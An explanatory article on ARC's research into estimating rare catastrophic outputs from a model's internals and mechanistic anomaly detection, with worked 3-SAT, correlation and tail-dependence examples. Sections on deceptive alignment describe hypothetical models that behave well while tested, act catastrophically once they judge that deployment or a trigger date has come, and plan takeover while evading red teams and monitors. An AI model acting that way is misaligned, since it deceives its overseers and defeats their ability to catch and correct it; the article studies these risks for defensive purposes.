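# Mechanistic anomaly detection and the estimation of rare catastrophic events from a model's internals

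## The two problems and why testing cannot settle them

Low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection are two research problems in AI safety. Both concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. Developers usually judge a network by running it on test inputs and checking the outputs. Researchers working on these two problems instead examine the network's weights and its activations, the values it computes between input and output.

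Low probability estimation means estimating how likely a model is to produce an output that is too rare to measure by random sampling. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input on which a model produces its output by a different internal mechanism than it uses on trusted data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, set out both problems in the form discussed here. It is looking for methods that would still work on AI systems far more capable than today's.

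### The engineering assistant

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, as its running example. Given a project description x, M suggests an action M(x). M's owners want help with many projects, but they want M never to suggest something that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. The definition covers the destruction of all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

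Two more pieces complete the set-up. A catastrophe detector C labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. An input distribution D assigns a probability to every input that M might receive. The quantity to estimate is then

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

This is the chance that an input from D leads the assistant to suggest a catastrophe. The notation treats M as deterministic, although chatbots pick their words partly at random. This makes little difference because one can count the random draws as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) explained in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work.

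ARC assumes that the detector C has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and that there can be a useful assistant that almost never triggers C. Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector, though ARC's default idea is to have a weaker, trusted AI inspect the assistant's suggestions. ARC also assumes that running C on every output after release would cost too much. If it didn't, the owners could block whatever C flags and worry less about how often the assistant triggers it, though blocking an output could itself do great harm in an emergency with no safe fallback.

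### What a clean test record shows

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw N inputs from D, run M on each and count the catastrophes. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. So if no catastrophes occur, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. Ten thousand trials without a catastrophe support only the claim that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

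An assistant that fails once in 100,000 inputs will get through 10,000 trials without a failure about 90% of the time, while one that fails once in a trillion will almost always do so. A clean record therefore favours the safer assistant by a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Testers would need three trillion clean trials to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a trillion. According to Hilton, the problem starts when an event is too rare to show up reliably in the number of runs available. Someone who can run the model a billion times has a fair chance of seeing no example of an event rarer than one in a billion.

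Rates this small matter because people use these systems so heavily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 catastrophic outputs daily, and a rate of one in a trillion means one about every three years. These figures assume that real queries follow D, and they may well not.

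Low but nonzero failure rates are also common in ordinary language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference the one-answer test had missed. An automated judge scored the answers, and over so many draws even a small rate of false alarms would inflate these figures. The events that worry ARC may be many orders of magnitude rarer than the failures that 10,000 samples can reveal.

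Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the test set. They measure how likely each tested query is to elicit the bad behaviour, then use the riskiest queries to project the risk from the even riskier ones that a larger deployment would contain. This is reasonable when risk rises smoothly from one query to the next, but there is no trend to project if the failure depends on a condition that no tested query comes near.

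### Adversarial training and its gaps

Besides testing M on random inputs, developers use adversarial training. A red team (people or programs playing the attacker) searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developers train M until those inputs no longer do. This directed search can reveal failures that random sampling would almost never find.

ARC gives three reasons why red-teaming can still miss some catastrophic inputs. Users may accidentally enter inputs the red team never considered. Others will search for catastrophic inputs deliberately, with more resources than the red team had, and people often get around the safeguards of new AI systems soon after release. Finally, an intelligent system may avoid acting catastrophically whenever it suspects it is in training.

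Search can also fail for a computational reason. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of bits. Computing it is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to work backwards from a desired string to an input that produces it. Suppose M misbehaves only when the hash of x begins with 40 zeros. A red team would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to find such an input. But someone who reads the program can estimate how often M misbehaves without finding one, by treating the bits as fair coin flips. The estimate is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), ARC's overview of its own programme, uses hash functions to make the point that we can sometimes explain how a model could produce an output even when we cannot find an input that makes it do so.

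ARC proposes instead to treat the red team as a process that generates inputs, and so as a distribution D. Even if this process has never found a catastrophic input, it may still have some small probability of finding one, which is again P(C(M(x)) = 1). A trustworthy estimate of that probability would provide information that a search that finds nothing does not.

### Deceptive alignment

ARC is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to let it pursue other aims later. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from every input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that 2032 has arrived, and then it does something completely different. To expose it by testing, a red team would have to write inputs that convince the model of the later date, and changing the dates on some newspaper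 articles may leave inconsistencies that a capable model notices. The example also shows why tiny probabilities matter, since an event with a probability of one in a trillion on the test inputs could become near certain once the inputs change.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated. He describes today's models as fixed on the immediate task and does not claim they are deceptively aligned. He worries that a model with ambitious aims, wanting only to be used as widely as possible, would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation.

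ARC argues that a deceptive model should have a raised tail probability, meaning a higher chance of the rare extreme outcome, because even an excellent judge of whether it is being tested will sometimes be wrong. If the model mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in ten billion inputs, and then acts, a red team that runs a hundred million tests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing. A benign model would also pass, but its true rate of catastrophic action should be far lower, because such actions are complex and a system does not design a doomsday device by accident, whereas the deceptive model sometimes takes such an action on purpose. If that is right, the estimate need not be precise, as long as it reflects that the model would deliberately act catastrophically under some conditions.

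Much the same reasoning applies to a model that cannot tell tests from deployment and misbehaves at random, once in ten billion inputs. It would very probably get through training, and at a billion queries a day it would misbehave after about ten days on average.

ARC acknowledges gaps in the argument. A deceptive model might act catastrophically only on one particular input that the red team cannot write, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve one day. If D assigns that input zero probability, even a perfect estimate over D will miss the danger. If M can identify catastrophic actions that C has no chance of recognising, it can take them and still appear benign. And if C raises false alarms on benign models more often than a deceptive model acts catastrophically, nobody could tell the two kinds of model apart.

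### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a case in which the available evidence can be manipulated. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. A machine learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will record over the next hour. On some new input, it predicts that they will show the diamond. The problem is to tell whether it predicts this because the diamond will be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's name for the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows instead of what a human observer would believe.

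A theft with perfect tampering produces the same recording as no theft, so a check on the recording gives the same result in both cases, no matter how common such thefts are or how many trials one runs.

ARC proposes examining why the model makes a prediction. Given a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault, there should be some explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model predicts that picture. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, and every pixel still matches. The usual explanation no longer applies, because the atoms have changed and the picture stays the same only because the robber took care to copy it.

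In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, also of ARC, compared this with ordinary anomaly detection. A factory can measure its widgets and discard those far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a system's reasoning, so an unusual input is not necessarily an anomaly. For example, a model that learned to add during training might be given larger numbers than it was trained on, which is not a problem if it adds them in the same way.

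Filan raised the harder case of a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50, after training that ended on day 40. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. A monitor could therefore flag the different result on day 50 without understanding what the model was about to do. Xu conceded that the same rule might flag a harmless novelty, such as the first input from a new calendar year. He argued that false alarms stay manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because something absent from a million clean cases should turn up only about once in a million. That bound does not carry over to a changed distribution, which is when a treacherous model would be most likely to act.

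### A rate and a verdict

Low probability estimation produces a rate over a whole distribution, which developers could use before release to choose between models or to train against. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead gives a verdict on a single input as it arrives. If an input is flagged, operators could shut the system down and retrain it on that input, although ARC notes that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could be a catastrophe.

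Both problems depend on an explanation of how the model's weights and inputs produce its behaviour. An algorithm must be able to read this explanation, even if a person can't. Estimating the rate of catastrophe requires the explanation to show which internal conditions would lead to one and how likely they are to occur together. Anomaly detection uses the explanation as its standard of what is usual. Progress on either problem might help with the other. ARC suggests that even a skilled thief might leave a detectable trace once in a trillion attempts, so estimating and minimising the probability of a trace could protect the vault without any examples of sophisticated tampering. Anomaly detection might in turn strengthen the detector C by separating actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M selected because they look harmless.

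ARC is betting that a single mathematical notion of explanation can support both uses, but few results back this so far. A comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* called the assumption undefended, and ARC acknowledged that its reply did not fully rebut the point.

Christiano published the anomaly detection proposal on 25 November 2022 and described it as joint work with Xu. Xu published the post on tail risk on 13 September 2024, reporting research with seven colleagues. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) puts estimating catastrophic failure at the centre of ARC's plan. ARC aims to do this without even one sample of catastrophic behaviour. The same post lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

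## Estimating without proof: assume independence, then correct

Treating the bits of a hash as fair coin flips gave an estimate of one in a trillion for a failure that no practical search could find. Mathematicians often reason this way when they can't prove an answer and haven't measured it. They work out what it should be if nothing unexpected links the parts of the problem. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do this, and ARC's later estimation methods build on their attempt.

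Estimating without proof starts from the presumption of independence. If we know how likely A and B each are, but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities to guess how often both happen. We keep that guess until someone notices a connection. The paper credits this rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who described it in 2012.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, are an example. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. The most important correction is that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Without corrections, assuming independence would also predict infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because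 one number in each pair is even.

### What goes in and what comes out

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about its structure, and returns a best guess, which may change with each new argument. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

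The first proof moved the estimate away from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that valid arguments will sometimes do this by chance. They add that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

Like a heuristic estimator, a proof checker takes a statement and an argument, but it returns a result only once the proof is complete, and one valid proof is enough to establish whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator always returns an estimate, and it must combine arguments that would raise the estimate with others that would lower it. Estimating is easier in one respect, because a proof has to rule out every connection that could change the answer, while an estimate only has to include the connections found so far.

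An example from ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* shows how this differs from sampling. Each number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who samples m numbers adds up their scores and divides by m, assuming that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones. A heuristic estimator starts with a guess of zero for every number, since there is no reason to expect either sign. It adds up the same m scores but divides by 2^30, because it doesn't treat one number's score as evidence about another's and so keeps its guess of zero for the untested numbers.

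A few samples can change an estimate substantially, but distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) would take about 2^256 samples. An argument about structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also hope that such arguments would explain why a quantity has the value it does, though they concede that they cannot formally define this kind of explanation. Sampling can't provide one, since it gives the same result even if the program has been scrambled until no one can read it.

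### Worked examples with 3-SAT

ARC's post on tail risk applies the method to 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause contains three entries, which are variables or negated variables, and it is true if at least one entry is true. The aim here is to estimate the chance that a random setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. ARC's example has three clauses over five variables:

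(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5)

Each clause fails on one of the eight settings of its variables, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, all three would hold with probability (7/8)^3 = 0.670. The actual probability is 0.625, because 20 of the 32 possible settings satisfy all three clauses.

The estimate is too high because no two of these clauses can fail together. The first fails only when x3 is true and the second only when x3 is false, and the other pairs conflict in the same way. Each clause fails with probability 1/8, so the probability that at least one fails is the sum, 3/8.

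Shared variables can also make the estimate too low. For (x1 or x2 or x3) and (x1 or x2 or x4), assuming independence gives (7/8)^2 ≈ 0.766, but the true probability is 13/16 = 0.8125. Each clause fails only when x1 and x2 are both false, so the clauses tend to fail together, and both hold on more settings than they would if they were independent.

ARC's first correction takes into account how many variables are true. If most entries in a formula are not negated, a setting with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once. For each possible number m of true variables, the method works out each clause's chance of holding, multiplies these chances, and then averages the results according to how common each m is. (For a single clause, ARC's post gives the chance that all three entries are true. A clause needs only one, so the figures here use one minus the chance that all three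 are false.)

In the two-clause formula, both clauses fail if no variable is true, and both hold if two or more are. If exactly one is true, each clause holds with probability 3/4, and the method multiplies the two probabilities to get 9/16. Of the 16 settings, 4 have one true variable and 11 have two or more, so the estimate is (4 × 9/16 + 11)/16 = 0.828, which is closer to the truth than 0.766.

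The correction takes little computation, but it only detects an overall imbalance between negated and unnegated entries. ARC's three-clause formula has five unnegated entries and four negated ones, and its estimate stays at 0.670. The method can also miss an imbalance in a single variable. Suppose a variable appears in 20 clauses, always unnegated. Half of all settings make it true and so satisfy all 20 clauses, which should raise the independence estimate about sevenfold.

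The second correction makes a separate estimate for each variable, allowing for how often that variable appears negated and unnegated. It then combines these estimates by linear regression, with weights that minimise the average squared error over a set of formulas. ARC uses the set of formulas that have the same variables in the same clauses but with each negation chosen at random. For that set, the regression amounts to adding up the variables' separate adjustments. In the three-clause formula, four variables each lower the estimate by 7/512, giving 0.615. In the two-clause formula, x1 and x2 each raise it by 1/64, giving 0.797.

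| Formula | Truth | Independence | Number of true variables | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clauses, five variables | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Two clauses, four variables | 0.8125 | 0.766 | 0.828 | 0.797 |

According to ARC, regression has a lower average squared error over random formulas than the first correction, but it can produce impossible answers. For a formula with 40 clauses over 12 variables, where each variable appears five times negated and five times unnegated, regression subtracts more than the original estimate and gives a probability of about −0.0008. One could replace negative answers with zero or use a different kind of regression, but ARC expects each fix to sacrifice some other desirable property, and which property to sacrifice depends on what the estimate is for.

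### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have:

- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that if an argument proves a quantity is at least zero, the estimate is too.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
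- It treats quantities as independent when no argument connects them.

In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they stated two of the six only informally. The estimator they tried for logical circuits often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Later work achieved some of this in restricted settings. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents an estimator for logical circuits and proves that it respects proofs. The estimator assigns probabilities to the circuits named in the arguments so that every proved inequality holds, then uses these values to estimate the probabilities of other circuits. Later that year, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still described a general heuristic estimator as hypothetical.

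Their paper adds a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. Then they want

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digits example, before seeing the proof about √101, the best guess for the estimate after seeing it is 90. If there were already reason to expect 91, the estimate should be 91 now.

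An algorithm could satisfy this equation by recognising expressions of that form and handling them as a special case, so satisfying it isn't evidence that the algorithm's other estimates are good. The researchers therefore tried a more concrete test, which requires the errors to average zero over a known family of problems and to be uncorrelated with a given set of simpler predictors. Linear regression on those predictors meets this condition automatically.

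The regression can be hard to compute. Its weights depend on how the predictors correlate, and the researchers proved that finding this correlation can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. This can happen with only two predictors, even for a task as simple to state as estimating the average product of correlated Gaussian variables. The researchers conjecture that no efficient method can merge the two predictors exactly. They found a way to merge them approximately, but it is efficient only if the predictors don't overlap too much.

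In a second case study, on a matrix quantity called the permanent, regression had the same problem as with 3-SAT. It sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. The researchers concluded that this approach was unlikely to work. There is still no general way to combine several arguments, even when each is sound and takes little compute to use.

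### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Even a perfect method for combining arguments can correct a wrong estimate only if some argument explains the error. For example, a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in whole numbers above zero, but treating sums of cubes and perfect cubes as unrelated suggests about three among numbers up to a million. There are none because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular algebraic identity, and there are no small solutions to start from. Someone who knew this could correct the estimate without a full proof.

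The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is always a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), a post from ARC, gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others.

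The evidence for this no-coincidence principle is mostly informal. Christiano, Neyman and Xu randomly sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They judged their own arguments without a formal standard, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

The principle allows some unlikely events to happen for no reason. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that each take 10 bits to specify and should each hold 1% of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should hold by chance. Coincidences need explaining only when far more of them occur than chance predicts.

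To make the principle testable, ARC restricted it to random reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit acts on 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of their outputs should too. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1000).

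Under ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, an efficient algorithm can check explanations of this coincidence. The algorithm receives a circuit and a short string of advice. It must accept every circuit that has the property when given suitable advice, and it must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. It can therefore wrongly accept some circuits, since far fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. If the conjecture is true, it suggests that rare behaviour leaves structure that an algorithm can find. If it is false, circuits with no discoverable explanation for their behaviour may be common, and trained networks could contain them.

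Nobody has settled the conjecture. Neyman reported that small circuits built to have the property had very obvious structure that explained it. This is encouraging, but small circuits have less room for hidden structure.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a test case closer to real AI systems. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because only then would an unusual pattern across inputs count as a coincidence. They studied very wide networks with random weights and worked out how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. It depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. If this function averages zero over a standard Gaussian, the correlation shrinks towards zero with depth; otherwise some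 correlation always remains. The S-shaped function tanh averages zero in this way, but the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does so only if one subtracts about 0.40 from its output.

They then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. This seems too common to serve as the test. Each input has a 2^(−n) chance of giving such an output, so if the outputs are independent, about 1/e of random networks, or 37%, would have the property. An algorithm that accepts all of these cannot reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the output entries would make the property rare.

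Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, and they point out that their networks are less random than ARC's circuits. The dependence between a circuit's outputs is exponentially small, but they show only that the dependence between a network's outputs is polynomially small at practical widths. Their networks are also untrained, while developers need to assess trained ones.

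### The objection from computational hardness

Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general. For example, suppose a model acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula F. An accurate estimate of how often this happens would reveal whether any input satisfies F. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can determine this for every 3-SAT formula.

In its post on tail risk, ARC replies that an estimate only needs to account for the information used to produce the model. If F is random, with three different variables in each of its C clauses, then (7/8)^C is exactly the average probability for such formulas. It may be wrong for this particular F, but it is a reasonable estimate for someone with no further information.

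Now suppose somebody chose a setting of 100 variables and then wrote 1,000 clauses that it satisfies. The independence estimate is about 10^(−58). The true probability is at least 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), because at least one setting works. Finding that setting from the clauses may be infeasible, but anyone who knows how the formula was written knows that it exists.

ARC applies the same reasoning to training. If training selected a model that sometimes acts catastrophically on purpose, then training had access to the information that made that selection possible, and an estimator with a similar amount of compute should be able to use it too. ARC plans to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it alongside training as structure appears in the weights. The estimator would only have to keep up with a process that developers already run, rather than solve arbitrary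 hard problems.

This answers the objection only if there is a way to identify and use the relevant information. ARC has not yet defined what the estimator should record during training, or in what form. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests some kind of compressed description. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle produce the game-playing network AlphaZero. But running that program means repeating the training, so the estimator may also need longer descriptions that take less time to run. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls many of these ideas half-baked. It says that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

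The estimator may also be unable to recover the information from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network were scrambled this way, analysing its weights alone would fail, which is why ARC wants to watch training as it happens.

ARC has not set an error bound for telling deceptive models from benign ones. The word "mechanistic" also lacks a formal definition. As a working rule, ARC never assumes that the unseen behaviour of a model, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour already seen.

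In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its post *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Researchers can check progress towards this goal on particular kinds of network without first settling what counts as an explanation.

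## How correlated evidence leads to underestimated risk

Assuming independence is riskiest when an estimate multiplies many small probabilities. Ignoring a correlation moved the estimate by a few percentage points in the 3-SAT examples, but it can make a product of twenty small probabilities wrong by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

### Twenty features at once

The Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk gives an example of such a product. Suppose the catastrophe detector represents each suggested action as a point in space, and flags the action if the point lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, researchers could look inside the model for a feature (a pattern of activation) that pushes the point out that way. If each of the 20 features is active on 1 input in 100, and the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability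 (1/100)^20 = 10^(−40). Even at a billion queries a day, this would almost certainly never happen.

In a hypothetical variant of this example, the 20 features share a common cause, a kind of input that turns up once in a million and activates all of them. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 10^(−6), or about a thousand catastrophes a day at the same level of use. Yet each feature's rate rises only from 1% to about 1.0001%, and a tester would need roughly ten billion inputs to distinguish that rise from sampling error. Checking the features in pairs would hardly help, because the correlation between any two is about 0.0001, which takes around a hundred million inputs to detect.

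A tester who ran several million inputs would probably see all 20 features active together and catch this cause. The same test would miss a cause that occurs once in a trillion inputs, and the estimate of 10^(−40) would still be too low by 28 orders of magnitude. That estimate can be right only if every cause that activates all 20 features together is at least that rare, and no amount of testing could establish this.

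If we know the 20 rates but not how the features are related, we can be sure only that all 20 are active together on between 0 and 1/100 of inputs. The 20 features can't all be active together more often than the rarest one is active, so the smallest rate is an upper bound. The lower bound is zero because two of the features might never be active on the same input. These are the Fréchet bounds. The constructed cases below, in which each feature is active on about 1 input in 100, show how much of this range is possible.

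| How the 20 features are related | Probability that all are active |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10^(−40) |
| Ten independent pairs, each pair always active together | 10^(−20) |
| Four independent groups of five, each group always active together | 10^(−8) |
| Independent, plus a cause that activates all 20 once in a million inputs | about 10^(−6) |
| All 20 always active together | 10^(−2) |

Measuring how often features coincide lowers the upper bound. If two features are active together on only 1 input in 10,000, the 20 can't all be active together more often than that. But N trials without a coincidence again give a bound of only about 3/N. To get below that, researchers need a reason to think the features don't share a cause.

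### Adding up evidence

Networks also combine evidence by addition. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds strongly if the sum is large enough, so many weak signals can together trigger a response that none could trigger alone.

In a constructed example, a model acts catastrophically if the total of 100 signals exceeds 50. Each signal is a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). If the signals are independent, their variances add up to 100, so the total has a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the total exceeds it with probability about 3 × 10^(−7).

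If the signals are correlated, the variance of the total also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of signals. With n signals of variance 1, the variances contribute n. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and if each pair has correlation r, they contribute n(n − 1)r. The variance of the total is therefore

n + n(n − 1)r = n(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 signals with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 100 + 990 = 1,090. The standard deviation rises to 33, so the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the signals are jointly Gaussian, their total is also Gaussian, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 0.065, more than 200,000 times the estimate that assumes independence.

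Even a correlation of 0.1 can greatly increase the variance of a sum of 100 signals, because that variance includes 9,900 covariances, one for each ordered pair, and only 100 individual variances. Signals have this correlation if, for example, 10% of each one's variance comes from a shared source and the rest from an independent source of its own. When the network adds the signals, the independent parts largely cancel out but the shared parts don't.

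| Pairwise correlation | Variance of the total | Probability that the total exceeds 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 50.5 | 1 × 10^(−12) |
| 0 | 100 | 3 × 10^(−7) |
| 0.01 | 199 | 2 × 10^(−4) |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 0.065 |

Assuming independence can still badly underestimate the risk when more evidence is required. With 1,000 signals and a threshold of 500, it gives a probability of about 10^(−56) that the total exceeds the threshold, but the probability is 0.058 if the signals have a correlation of 0.1, because their shared source alone can push the total over the threshold.

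Negative correlation makes the independence estimate too high, because a high value of one signal tends to come with lower values of the others. At a correlation of −0.005, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 300,000. Features can also be mutually exclusive. If one is active only on French text and another only on English text, an input in a single language never activates both, even though the product of their rates is above zero. An overestimate won't hide a dangerous model, but it may make a benign one look dangerous, and the estimate is meant to distinguish the two.

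The more signals there are, the weaker a negative correlation shared by every pair must be. With 100 signals, every pair could have a correlation close to 1, but the pairs can't all have correlations below −1/99, because the variance of the total would then be negative.

The error in this example is easy to find, since a few hundred samples are enough to show that the total has a standard deviation of about 33 rather than 10. Using the corrected value in the Gaussian formula gives the right probability, because the means and covariances of jointly Gaussian signals determine their whole distribution.

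### When every pair looks independent

Quantities can depend on each other in ways that are missed when they are examined only in pairs. For example, suppose two bits record two fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a third bit is 1 exactly when the first two agree. The four possible results are 001, 010, 100 and 111, all equally likely. Any two of the bits are independent, because each of their four combinations appears once in that list. Yet the probability that all three bits equal 1 is 1/4, twice the 1/8 obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities.

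If the third bit is instead 1 when the first two differ, the possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the three bits never all equal 1. Each bit is still fair and each pair is still independent. Someone who has measured only single bits and pairs therefore can't tell whether the probability that all three equal 1 is 1/4 or zero.

The gap grows with the number of bits. Five fair coins can form 31 different groups of one or more coins. After the coins are tossed, each group gets a bit, which is 1 if the group contains an even number of tails (including none) and 0 otherwise. Any two of these bits are independent, but all 31 equal 1 exactly when all five coins land heads, which has probability 1/32. Treating all 31 bits as independent gives 2^(−31), about one in two billion.

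A Gaussian fit does little better. The sum of the 31 bits has mean 15.5 and variance 7.75, so a sum of 31 is about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a chance of about one in 80 million of reaching 31. This estimate is too low by a factor of more than two million, even though every mean and covariance is exactly right.

To catch such cases, an estimator has to track how three or more quantities vary together, and the computation this requires grows quickly. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and listing the probability of every combination of active and inactive features takes more than a million numbers. A layer of 1,000 units has about 166 million triples. An estimator for a large network can't record all of these, so it needs some way to choose the dependences that matter.

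### Extremes that occur together

The risk of a rare catastrophe depends especially on whether quantities reach extreme values on the same inputs, which statisticians call tail dependence. They measure it as the chance that one quantity is in its top 1% when another is in its own top 1%, then repeat this for ever smaller fractions. For two jointly Gaussian quantities with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 13% for the top 1% and 5% for the top 0.1%. As the fraction shrinks, the chance falls towards zero for Gaussian quantities with any correlation below 1, but for some other distributions it levels off above zero, so even the most extreme values continue to coincide.

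If a network's units use the ReLU function and have no bias terms, doubling the input doubles every activation. An unusually large input can therefore make many activations large at once, even if those activations are uncorrelated.

In a constructed example, two signals are independent standard Gaussians, except that on one input in 1,000 both are multiplied by five. Their correlation is still zero because their signs are independent. Both exceed 5 with probability about 0.001 × 0.159² = 2.5 × 10^(−5), where 0.159 is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 1.

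Multiplying the signals' true separate rates gives 2.5 × 10^(−8), which is a thousand times too low because their extremes coincide. A joint Gaussian with the right means, variances and correlation gives about 1.5 × 10^(−13), which is more than 100 million times too low because a Gaussian also underestimates how often each individual signal is extreme.

Means, variances and correlations are averages over all inputs, so a small fraction of inputs barely affects them. In this example, the unusual inputs raise each signal's variance from 1 to only 1.024. The Gaussian would fit the other 99.9% of inputs almost perfectly, and a researcher who checked it on a few hundred inputs would probably see nothing wrong.

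### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same error. Reactors have backup equipment, such as a second emergency generator that can start if the first fails. If each generator fails 1 in 100 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail only 1 in 10,000 times. But a single faulty maintenance procedure could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

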